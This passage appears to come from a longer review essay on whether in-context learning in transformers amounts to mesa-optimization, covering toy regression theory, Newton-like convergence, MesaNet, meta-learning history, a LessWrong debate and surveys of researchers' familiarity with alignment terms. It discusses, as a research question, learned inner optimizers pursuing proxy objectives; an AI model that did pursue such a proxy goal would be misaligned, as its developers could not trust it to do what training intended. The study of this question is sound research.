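$$\frac{1}{2}\big[(-1)\cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot 2\big] = -1.5 \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \frac{1}{2}\big[(-2)\cdot 1 + (-4)\cdot 2\big] = -5$$

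No value matrix could turn both −2 and −4 into −1 and still work for other examples, because multiplying by a matrix can't extract a sign. Minimizing absolute error would require a different layer, which would be just as fixed.

If nostalgebraist is right, the layer has no objective apart from its arithmetic, so it makes no sense to ask whether it has the right one. Inner alignment would then be the wrong concept for these networks, whether or not they were safe.

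The charge of vacuity seems too strong, though. Describing the layer as reducing squared error led to a prediction that could have failed, unlike a function invented after the fact to match a program's behaviour. The layer was trained to be applied once, but it kept reducing the error when it was applied 50 times with scaled-down updates. Given the points (1, 3) and (2, 6), it moves towards a slope of 3. It can't switch from squared error to another measure, but the minimum it moves towards changes with each prompt.

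The discussion left open how much flexibility an optimizer needs. In response to nostalgebraist, a participant imagined a network that could switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or one that could switch when a single internal parameter was changed. The participant suspected that there might be no clear cutoff for how much of a network one could replace before it became a different network, as with other terms in alignment such as "agent". Johannes von Oswald, who also took part, limited the claims to simple problems and to transformers made only of attention layers, and mentioned plans for experiments on language.

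### Prompts with only one reading

Another critic on the forum had read the work to learn how GPT models use examples, and found the task too unlike a real prompt. A real prompt might list questions about capital cities, each with its answer, and end on "What is the capital of Germany?" The model very probably learned the answer in training, and the examples mainly show it which task to perform. Without them, it could reasonably continue with another quiz question or a remark that geography is boring. A regression prompt contains all the data for the problem. It also leaves no ambiguity about the task, which is always to fit a function, and the researchers trained the network specifically to do that.

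This objection matters for inner alignment because a proxy depends on ambiguity. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) studies prompts in which two features predict the labels equally well. For instance, one label could appear only on positive comments about films and the other only on negative comments about food. These examples don't show whether to classify by sentiment or by topic, just as the small mazes didn't show whether to go to the end or to the arrow. According to the paper, most tasks are probably highly underspecified because a prompt has space for only a few examples. The model can then succeed only if its existing bias suits the task or something else, such as a change to the prompt, supplies the missing information.

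The training also differs. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) points out that language models are trained to predict the next word in natural text, and that their ability to learn from examples emerges during that training. Garg and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks on the same family of tasks they later tested them on. Shen and colleagues consider linear regression reasonable for analysis, but find it misleading to call both cases "in-context learning".

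Shen and colleagues also looked for signs of gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. In a model of that size, the hand-built construction would require more than 99.99% of the weights in the key and query matrices to be zero, but far fewer of the real weights are near zero. When the researchers gave the model eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, its predictions depended on the order. Order makes no difference in ordinary gradient descent on a batch, which averages over the examples. LLaMA-7B may therefore not be minimizing a simple sum of errors. That weakens any attempt to use the toy results to alarm or reassure people about language models. The lack of room for a proxy goal in a regression task is little evidence about how much room there is in a language model.

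Theorists can reply that every science begins with cases it can solve. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare solvable models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which gave physicists intuitions about much more complicated systems. The strategy has already worked in machine learning. Theorists removed all the nonlinear parts from deep networks and calculated that training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones.

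Simon and colleagues also point out that another simplification, which makes the network linear in its weights, gives accurate predictions for some purposes but doesn't capture how networks develop new internal features during training. Anyone studying those features has to use another model. The standard regression task has much the same limitation for studying inner alignment, since it is tractable partly because its prompts have only one reading.

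Theorists are already adding some of the missing complications. Maleki and colleagues list classification and sequences of discrete symbols among the open problems. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) uses a synthetic regression task with a hidden noise term, and compares the noise to the unstated meaning of an ambiguous sentence such as "He was stuck in a tough spot", which an earlier example in the prompt can clarify. The paper says that the connection to natural language is not immediately obvious. *In-Context Learning with Representations* deliberately includes prompts with too few examples to determine the function, so its transformer has to give one answer among many that fit. The paper evaluates that answer by comparing the transformer's performance with the best possible strategy's. The early papers had a good reason to leave out proxy objectives, because they were starting with simple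 cases, but that reason is less convincing for prompts like these.

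## The view that the field asks about capability and takes the objective as given

Wrong objectives may also be missing from this literature because researchers assume a right one when they frame their questions. Theorists mostly study how well a model learns: which procedures an architecture can carry out, how quickly these reach an answer, how many examples they need and what the training data must contain. To measure any of this, they must first decide what counts as a good answer. They usually choose a small squared error and then take that objective as given.

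### Which procedures a transformer can run

Expressivity is the range of functions or algorithms that an architecture can represent. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) constructed weights that let transformers carry out many standard statistical methods on the examples in a prompt. These methods include least squares, ridge regression (the regularized least squares described above), Lasso and logistic regression. Lasso penalizes the absolute size of the slopes and sets many of them to zero, while logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label.

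Their theorem on ridge regression begins with a definition:

$$w_{\text{ridge}} = \arg\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

For any penalty $\lambda$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, they prove, some transformer predicts within $\varepsilon$ of ridge regression on every reasonably well-behaved prompt. It needs at most three attention heads (units that run in parallel) in each layer, and this many layers:

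$$L = \Big\lceil 2\kappa \log\frac{B_x B_w}{2\varepsilon} \Big\rceil + 1$$

$B_x$ and $B_w$ limit the size of the inputs and slopes, and $\kappa$ grows when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. If $\kappa$ is 5 and $B_x B_w$ is 10, 64 layers are enough for an error of 0.01 and 87 for an error of 0.001, so ten times the precision takes 23 more layers. With noisy data, a transformer of this kind can also achieve the best rate possible for any method, coming within about $d\sigma^2/N$ of the best linear predictor's error, where $d$ is the number of variables, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $N$ the number of examples.

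The definition in this theorem sets the objective before the transformer is introduced, and success means a small $\varepsilon$ or a small excess error. The theorem for Lasso has the same form with a different penalty. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, ridge regression gives a slope of 1.67 and Lasso a slope of 1.8, so their predictions at $x = 3$ are 5 and 5.4. Some transformer weights approximate ridge regression and others approximate Lasso, so a theorem about expressivity can't show which of the two objectives a trained network has, and Bai and colleagues never offered it for that purpose.

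Bai and colleagues came closer to studying the choice of an objective with what they call algorithm selection. One of their constructions fits ridge regression with several penalties to some of the examples in the prompt, then keeps the penalty that best predicts the rest. Another uses summary statistics of the prompt to decide whether to run linear or logistic regression. In an experiment with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, a single trained transformer came close to the lowest possible error at both, which ridge regression with one fixed penalty could not do. Such a transformer resembles the network that a participant in the Alignment Forum discussion had imagined, which would switch between losses depending on the prompt. Bai and colleagues present algorithm selection as a skill, comparable to a statistician's choice of method, and they again judge the choice by prediction error.

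### How fast it reaches the answer

Researchers also disagree about which algorithm trained transformers use, and much of the evidence concerns how fast it converges. The central question in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), by Fu, Chen and colleagues, is "What convergence rate does the algorithm Transformers learn for linear regression achieve?" They argued that the rate rules out plain gradient descent and points to something like Newton's method.

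The iterative Newton's method finds the least-squares slope by approximating an inverse. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum of $x^2$ is 5, the sum of $xy$ is 10, and the slope is 10 times the inverse of 5. Starting from a guess $m_0$ for that inverse, the method repeats

$$m_{k+1} = 2m_k - 5m_k^2$$

and uses $10\,m_k$ as its slope. The table compares it with gradient descent at a step size of 0.2, with both starting from a slope of 1.

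| Updates | Slope from gradient descent | Slope from Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.9375 | 1.99997 |

Each gradient step halves the remaining distance to 2. Newton's method squares the relative error each time, and gradient descent needs 15 updates to get as close as Newton's method does in four.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on the 20-variable task from Garg and colleagues. They then retrained only its output stage, once for each layer, to read off the network's prediction at that depth. Each of the middle layers made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. To match this, gradient descent would have needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with depth. In a harder version, the inputs had 100 times as much variance in some directions as in others. The transformer still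 matched about 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge.

Fu and colleagues also constructed a transformer that performs $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers, using three layers to set up the first guess and five to produce the prediction. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, extended such constructions to logistic regression. Fu and colleagues are careful about naming the algorithm, because another method that uses curvature information also fits their measurements. They also mention a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can reach similar speeds.

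None of this affects the objective, because gradient descent and Newton's method both end at the least-squares solution. Both sides of the dispute assume the network is approaching that solution and disagree about how it does so. Fu and colleagues checked that the last few layers essentially compute it. This is some evidence about the objective, but the prompts had exact answers, so many other objectives would have led to the same slopes.

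### What training finds, and how many examples it needs

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training finds suitable weights for one layer of linear self-attention. They fixed the training loss as

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y}_{\text{query}} - w^\top x_{\text{query}})^2\big]$$

averaged over all possible prompts. The loss is not convex, so training could in principle get stuck. They showed that gradient descent with infinitely small steps nevertheless reaches a global minimum from suitable starting weights. (Zheng and colleagues later proved a result of this type for next-item prediction.)

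Their proof also gives the trained layer's prediction as a formula. For one input variable with a variance of 1, it is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{x_{\text{query}}}{1 + 2/N}\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i$$

where $N$ is the number of examples in each training prompt and $M$ the number in the test prompt. A layer trained on prompts of 10 examples divides every slope by 1.2. If the true slope is 2, its estimate settles at 1.67 however many examples it receives. After training on prompts of 100 examples, it settles at 1.96.

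In general, the layer's error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by an amount that shrinks like $1/M + 1/N^2$. With 20 independent variables of variance 1, always answering zero gives an average squared error of 20. Test prompts of 210 examples are enough to reduce the part of the bound that depends on $M$ to 2, and training prompts of 67 examples do the same for the part that depends on $N$. Least squares needs only 20 exact examples to make no error, so the layer has poor sample efficiency, meaning it needs many examples to reach a given error.

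Zhang and colleagues also worked out how unfamiliar prompts affect the layer's predictions. If the prompts are long, noise in the answers and unusual queries do little harm, but larger inputs do more. When all inputs are three times their usual size, the predictions are nine times the right answer, because the layer's weights contain a fixed correction for the typical spread of the training inputs. Training on inputs whose spread varied from prompt to prompt did not solve the problem. In one such case, the average prediction was a third of the right answer. Larger transformers with softmax did better, but were still less accurate than least squares when the variances were nine times those in training.

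In this framework, a model succeeds if its average error is close to that of the best linear predictor. Its failure on larger inputs then counts as a robustness problem with a known cause and an obvious direction for further work.

### How varied the training tasks must be

The standard regression task uses an unlimited number of functions. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied what happens when the number is limited. They trained each transformer on a fixed set of up to about a million linear functions of eight variables, with up to 16 noisy examples per prompt, and tested it on functions outside the set.

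They compared each network with two methods. The first averages the functions in the training set, weighted by how well each fits the prompt, and is optimal when every function comes from that set. The second is ridge regression, which is optimal when the slopes are drawn from a normal distribution. Suppose the training set contained only the slopes 1 and 4, and the prompt gave the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). The first method would produce an average slope very close to 1, which fits better than 4, and predict 3 for $x = 3$. Ridge regression with the noise level from the experiment would predict 5.7.

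With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the method based on the training set, and did badly on new functions. The behaviour changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Longer training on the same functions moved the network further from ridge regression below this threshold and closer to it above. The threshold roughly doubled when the number of variables doubled, although the space of possible functions grows exponentially. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold.

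Raventós and colleagues measure success by low error on new functions. However, the training loss covered only the functions in the training set, and the method based on that set would have achieved a lower loss than ridge regression. Above the threshold, the network still ended up with ridge regression, the method the researchers wanted, although training had not fully rewarded it.

Someone using the 2019 vocabulary might find this the most interesting result in the paper, because it shows a welcome gap between the base objective and the learned procedure. Raventós and colleagues cite the source of that vocabulary, Hubinger and colleagues, in their first paragraph, where they call in-context learning "potentially harmful" and explain that the learning algorithm emerges from training without being built in. They then ask whether in-context learning can solve fundamentally new tasks, and which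 algorithm it uses. Their closing discussion covers the diversity of language data and the shape of the training loss, and doesn't return to harm.

### Building the optimizer into the network

Questions about capability also lead to better models. If a transformer needs many layers to approximate least squares, an engineer can design one layer that solves the problem outright. In "Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers", von Oswald and colleagues introduced such a design, the mesa-layer. Where linear attention adds up values weighted by their scores, the mesa-layer finds the matrix that best maps the keys $k$ seen so far to their values $v$, and applies it to the current query:

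$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert\Phi\rVert^2}{2\lambda}$$

With keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 4, and $\lambda = 1$, the layer computes a slope of 2 / (1 + 1) = 1 after the first pair and 10 / (5 + 1) = 1.67 after the second. Training sets the penalty strength $\lambda$, and a smaller $\lambda$ would bring the slope closer to 2. The layer updates its solution with each new item instead of starting again.

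On the synthetic sequences, six layers of linear attention were almost as accurate as a single mesa-layer. The strongest model in the study had one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer, and it outperformed standard transformers with seven attention layers. This also supported the paper's theory, because if transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a layer that solves it exactly should help.

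The original mesa-layer was impractical for language because it had to process a sequence one item at a time. With about 400 million weights, it trained roughly ten times more slowly than its competitors. It also couldn't be trained with forget gates, which let older items fade, and its perplexity (a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token) was about 23% worse. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) removed both obstacles. Its version of the layer solves the equations for many positions at once, using the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution step by step.

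The models each have a billion weights, were trained on 50 billion tokens of text, and differ only in the layer that mixes information between tokens. Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet in the table are recurrent models like MesaNet. They compress all earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer keeps every earlier token available.

| Model | Perplexity on government reports | Reasoning over longer passages (%) | Recall from the context (%) | Unscrambling words after 100 examples (%) |
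|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 10.42 | 41.62 | 37.67 | 4.19 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.88 | 44.84 | 39.54 | 8.90 |
| MesaNet | 9.80 | 45.03 | 41.79 | 10.10 |
| Transformer | 9.69 | 45.54 | 52.27 | 6.98 |

MesaNet's gains over Gated DeltaNet are mostly small, and the transformer is still far ahead at recalling details from the context. MesaNet predicted text better than the transformer early in a sequence and worse later on. It also needs more computation than other recurrent models when it runs, which its designers call its biggest shortcoming. Stopping the solver once its solution is accurate enough cut the average from 30 steps to about 9 with no loss of quality. Asking how well transformers optimize has still been quite productive, since it led from experiments on toy sequences to this layer.

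Engineers have continued in this direction under the name "test-time training". According to *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026), the term first referred to adapting a model to data unlike its training data, and now also covers layers that fit a small inner model to the sequence as they read it. *ParaTTT* (2026) addresses how to run such layers in parallel when the inner model is deep. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) starts from a regression problem and describes a layer by the class of functions it can fit and the algorithm that fits them.

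*Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) treats the inner loss as one of two design choices, the other being the structure of the inner model. Options for the loss include the squared error and the inner product loss. For keys 1 and 2 and values 2 and 4, the inner product loss is $-10w$, where $w$ is the slope of the inner model. This loss keeps falling as $w$ rises, so no slope is best, and it would make a strange goal. But a single gradient step on it produces linear attention, which takes little compute and works well. Engineers judge an inner loss by the accuracy and speed of the whole network, much as they would judge the number of layers.

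### Whether the premise hides the question

An alignment researcher could object that all this work takes the network's objective as given, when that objective is what they most want to find out. For example, a proof that starts from the minimum of a squared error assumes that the network's objective is to minimize that error.

The layer that Zhang and colleagues analysed shows what can drop out of sight. After training on long prompts with inputs of variance 1, its slope is simply the average of $xy$. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), that is 5, although the right slope is 2. Up to a constant, the squared error on these pairs is the function on the left, and the layer's slope is the exact minimum of the function on the right:

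$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2.5)\,w^2 - 5w \qquad\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1)\,w^2 - 5w$$

The only difference is that the average of $x^2$ in training, 1, replaces the average in this prompt, 2.5. On long prompts with ordinary inputs, the two functions are practically the same. We can therefore describe the layer either as optimizing the right objective with a crude shortcut or as perfectly minimizing a proxy. Zhang and colleagues compare every prediction with the best linear predictor, which leads naturally to the first description. For one layer, the choice is probably a matter of taste, since both descriptions imply the same errors and repairs. With a more capable inner optimizer, it would matter a great deal whether the fault lay in the search or in the objective.

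Theorists can reasonably reply that this is an ordinary division of labour. Someone who proves how fast an algorithm sorts a list doesn't have to show that the list needed sorting. An error rate has no meaning without a target, and other researchers are free to take the same theorem and change the target. Capability research also gives them tools for doing so. Writing down the second function above required Zhang and colleagues' exact formula, because accuracy figures alone would not have been enough. Fu and colleagues recovered the slopes implied by a network's predictions to compare algorithms, and the same technique could compare objectives on prompts where their minima differ.

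In *MesaNet*, though, the objective is only partly given in advance. The engineers chose a squared error with a penalty, but training determines the keys and values, and therefore what each attention head fits to what. Von Oswald and colleagues relate their work to that of Hubinger and colleagues because training discovers the inner objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves". They also report that these objectives differ widely between heads and layers. They measured how hard each problem is to solve numerically, and in almost every layer they found one or two heads whose problems became harder as the text grew longer. That is the right measurement for saving computation, but it doesn't show what those heads are fitting, which somebody interested in inner alignment would want to know first.

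A division of labour also requires someone to do the other half of the work. An early version of the paper that introduced the mesa-layer invited safety researchers to do so, but a later version omitted the invitation.

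## The view that the two communities use different words

Theorists of in-context learning may have been writing about learned optimizers under older names. When Hubinger and colleagues coined the word "mesa-optimization" in 2019, machine learning researchers had been working on systems that learn how to learn for about thirty years and had their own words for the parts. If this difference in vocabulary explains why these theorists rarely mention inner alignment, then much of the discussion that seems to be missing exists in other terms, and anyone who searches papers for "inner alignment" will overlook it.

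### Learning to learn, from 1987 to 2016

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis on learning how to learn proposed evolving programs that improve other programs, then improving those programs in the same way. In 1992 he described a neural version, the fast weights that Schlag and colleagues later linked to linear attention. Gradient descent trains a slow network, which then sets the fast weights as inputs arrive. In the hand-built attention layer from the earlier example, the fast weight is the estimated slope. The layer divides the step size of 0.4 by the number of examples, so each pair adds $0.2 \times x \times y$ to the slope. The slope rises from 0 to 0.4 after the pair (1, 2) and to 2 after (2, 4). The slow weights are the layer's matrices, which stay the same throughout.

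Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell came closer still to current experiments in 2001, in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. At each step the network received a new input together with the correct answer to the previous one:

$$(x_1, \text{–}),\; (x_2, y_1),\; (x_3, y_2),\; \ldots$$

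In the running example, the network would receive 1 with no answer, then 2 with the answer for 1 (2), then 3 with the answer for 2 (4), and it should output 6. The function changed from sequence to sequence. After training, the network could learn new quadratic functions of two variables with its weights frozen. Garg and colleagues gave transformers much the same test 21 years later.

In 2016, Duan and colleagues' *RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning* and Wang and colleagues' *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* extended the idea to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good outcomes. Both groups trained recurrent networks on many related tasks and fed each network its own last action and reward, so that it could use its memory to identify the current task. The slow learning in the first title is the training, and the fast learning is what the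 network does afterwards with fixed weights. Both groups used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs.

Research on in-context learning inherited this vocabulary. Brown and colleagues refer to outer and inner loops, and Garg and colleagues use the term "meta-learning". That term is still in use, and Lehman (2025) applies it to a subfield in a commentary on a new reinforcement learning method. Theorists therefore already have several names for a learning procedure inside a trained network, and readers at a machine learning conference are more likely to know these than a word from 2019.

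### Where the translation fails

Hubinger and colleagues discuss both 2016 papers and report the argument of Wang and colleagues that a network able to solve very varied tasks without retraining must contain its own learning procedure. They write that such research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of anything in machine learning at the time.

Hubinger and colleagues still wanted a separate word, "mesa-optimization". In meta-optimization, the task itself is to optimize, because the developers set out to produce a good learner. Mesa-optimization can arise on any task that a network performs better by running an optimization, and the developers may not want it to. Garg and colleagues trained their transformer only to learn new functions, so "meta-learning" describes it well. GPT-3 was trained to predict text, so its ability to learn from examples is closer to the situation for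 which Hubinger and colleagues coined "mesa-optimization". Their term replaced "optimization daemons", which alignment researchers had used before and which Hubinger and colleagues considered misleading because it made the inner optimizer sound human.

The table pairs the closest terms from the two communities. Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that happens to predict the answer in the training data, such as grass in photographs of cows.

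| Machine learning term | Nearest alignment term | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loop | Base optimizer | Very little, since both mean the training procedure |
| Inner loop | Mesa-optimizer | The requirement of a search guided by an objective. An inner loop can be any adaptation to the prompt, including a simple counting rule |
| In-context loss | Mesa-objective | The possibility that nobody knows the objective. Researchers usually write down an in-context loss and compare the network with it, while a mesa-objective is whatever the network actually uses |
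| Distribution shift | Proxy objective | What the network does in response. The term describes a change in the data |
| Shortcut learning | Proxy objective | The pursuit of a goal. A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on, and the model need not be trying to achieve anything |

The agent in the maze shows what the last two rows leave out. "Distribution shift" describes the arrow's move to the middle, and "shortcut learning" adds that the agent relied on the arrow. Both terms apply whether the agent wanders because the arrow no longer marks the end or plans an efficient route to the arrow. It has a proxy objective only in the second case.

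Hubinger and colleagues do relate their problem to existing machine learning research, though. They class inner alignment as a robustness problem, in which a system stops doing well on its training objective when conditions change. They also compare the difficulty of identifying a network's objective to one in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour and usually find that several rewards fit.

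The older vocabulary of meta-learning can also express the worry in full. A theorist could write that the inner loop minimizes a loss that agrees with the outer loop's loss only on the training tasks. Any reader of the meta-learning literature would understand that sentence, and it states the inner alignment problem quite exactly without using any alignment terms. So although the difference in vocabulary explains why a paper might lack the words "inner alignment", it doesn't explain why the paper leaves out the problem itself.

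### The dispute over Botvinick's account

In 2020, readers of LessWrong, a discussion site closely connected to the Alignment Forum, argued about whether to describe one result in the new vocabulary or the old. A post there summarized an interview with Matthew Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, and a 2018 paper that continued the work of Wang and colleagues. Botvinick recalled that the group had trained recurrent networks on series of related tasks and then been surprised to notice that the networks were running a learning algorithm nobody had designed. A memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks seemed to be enough to produce it.

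The networks kept getting better at new tasks after the researchers froze their weights. On a bandit problem whose payoffs alternated between stable and volatile periods, a network learned faster during the volatile ones, as people do. Botvinick and colleagues suggested that the brain works similarly, with the dopamine system training a second learning algorithm in the prefrontal cortex.

The post's author considered this a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that training tends strongly towards it. One commenter was amazed that a network could learn with frozen weights and concluded that mesa-optimization was probably common and hard to avoid. The site's moderators chose the post as recommended reading.

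Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, replied that the result was basic reinforcement learning theory. A bandit problem shows why. Suppose that an arm's chance of paying out is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After $w$ wins in $n$ pulls, the chance of a win on the next pull is

$$\frac{w+1}{n+2}$$

An arm with one win in three pulls has a 0.4 chance of winning, and an untried arm has a 0.5 chance, so the agent should switch. If the first arm had won twice, its chance would be 0.6, and it would look better than the untried one. The agent's choices change with experience even though the formula stays fixed. Any good policy for this task has to keep track of past rewards, and reinforcement learning usually finds good policies on tasks this simple. Shah concluded that nobody who knew the theory should have been surprised or changed their mind about mesa-optimization.

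Shah also objected that readers were using "mesa-optimization" in two ways. If it means that the weights encode a search algorithm, the experiments provided almost no evidence for it, because they measured behaviour, and a policy can behave well without searching. If it means only that a trained policy learns without gradient descent, practically any intelligent system produced by reinforcement learning will do it, so another example adds nothing. Shah said that machine learning researchers could hardly be blamed for ignoring a community that made such mistakes.

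Some replies defended the readers. One commenter suggested that people who don't know reinforcement learning were right to update their views, even if those who do know it may have had no reason to. Another pointed out that many machine learning experts have never worked on reinforcement learning. A third worried that such a harsh response would discourage people from reporting when a leading laboratory seemed to have found something risky.

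The post's author replied that most of Botvinick's co-authors had published on machine learning before, so their surprise was hard to attribute to ignorance. The author also noted that the 2016 work had described trained networks as full learning algorithms in much the same language, and that its results from one experiment suggested that a network planned ahead using an internal model of its task. The author further argued that a network that quickly finds its way out of unfamiliar mazes is surely searching for the exit in some sense.

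Shah accepted the description of these networks as learning algorithms and agreed that the researchers' surprise was evidence against the claim that specialists would find the result obvious. But Shah saw no reason for a large change in belief. Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, largely sided with Shah, agreeing that the result was not new and revealed little about the network's internal structure. Hubinger had voted for the post anyway to encourage readers to engage with academic research.

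In a follow-up post, the author asked why readers saw mesa-optimization in these agents but rarely in GPT-3, which also improves at a task with its weights frozen, and suspected that text prediction sounds more harmless than reinforcement learning. Suppose a network predicts the weather from a record of sunny and rainy days. If rain always lasts two days, the network can learn that as a fact. If the pattern changes from one record to the next, the network has to work out the current pattern from the record. As the patterns become more varied, a good predictor starts to look like a general learning algorithm. The author saw no sharp boundary between learning fixed facts and running a general learning algorithm, but thought a network's place between them mattered for safety, because training constrains a network less when it learns more of its behaviour on the fly.

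The dispute partly supports the vocabulary explanation. "A policy that depends on its history" and "mesa-optimizer" can describe the same network, and the unfamiliar word made a familiar result look alarming. But Shah thought the underlying worry had some basis, and regretted that the Forum treated mesa-optimizers separately from systems whose capabilities generalize to new situations but whose objectives don't. That description uses ordinary machine learning terms and includes the system's objective, which "inner loop" leaves out.

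### Do researchers know the alignment terms?

Shah remarked in passing that most people in machine learning had never heard of mesa-optimization. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew four other alignment terms. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme. Respondents rated their familiarity with each term on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

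| Term | Meaning | All (%) | Academics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33 | 30 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that become more capable than people | 58 | 63 |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals seeking the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63 | 70 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77 | 80 |
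| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data | 43 | 26 |
| Markov random fields | Representing the dependencies between random variables as a network | 41 | 44 |

At the other end of the scale, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, compared with 21% for instrumental convergence. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Some of the unfamiliarity with alignment is ordinary specialization, since more than two fifths of the academics barely knew the machine learning term "Markov random field". But the specialized alignment terms were still considerably less familiar than the machine learning terms.

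These figures apply only loosely to people who study in-context learning. Field did not ask about inner alignment or mesa-optimization, or report results by research topic, and a sample of 111 could have included only a handful of these specialists. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Specialists in in-context learning could also know more about mesa-optimization than other experts do, because they read and cite the papers by von Oswald and colleagues that use the word.

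Some respondents held the idea without being familiar with the term. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but only 37% knew even a little about that concept. Even if all of that 37% agreed with the statement, at least another 14% of the sample agreed while knowing no more than the concept's name. Most respondents (77%) also thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people unfamiliar with the term clearly still cared about the risks.

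Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. The data support this only weakly. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. This may be partly because people who already worry about AI read more about it. Field also had respondents read a short passage, which for some was an argument for taking AI risk seriously, and their opinions barely changed.

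Vocabulary may affect what researchers read. Field cites Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with about 100 AI experts, in which machine learning researchers preferred material that was technical rather than philosophical and written for them by other machine learning researchers. Hubinger and colleagues' paper, which begins by defining "mesa" and comparing neural networks to bottle caps, may lose such readers early. But this can't explain why theorists who did read and cite it (Von Oswald and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Raventós and colleagues) didn't test whether an inner objective was the wrong one.

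### Who cites whom

Separate vocabularies can keep researchers apart. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes two fields that do very similar work. Reward models score a language model's outputs so that training can improve them, and evaluation metrics score outputs to measure their quality. The paper analysed roughly 10,000 citations per year for each field and found few between them. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers. Theorists and alignment researchers could miss each other's work on learned optimizers in the same way.

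Some separation is normal even between large neighbouring fields. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) analysed 573,126 citations in papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Each field cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would have if papers had been cited at random. Every pair of fields cited each other less than expected, although vision papers cited machine learning at close to the expected rate. Language processing was comparatively isolated from the other two. Research on in-context learning draws on both language processing and machine learning, so it already spans two fields that cite each other less than expected, even without counting alignment.

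AI safety research is also divided from AI ethics research. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. A small number of authors provided most of the links between the two. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found a similar pattern in citations, with 75% of AI ethics papers never referring to AI safety and only about 5% of all papers in the study engaging substantively with the other field. Both studies compare safety with ethics, so they are at best indirect evidence of any divide between safety research and the theory of in-context learning.

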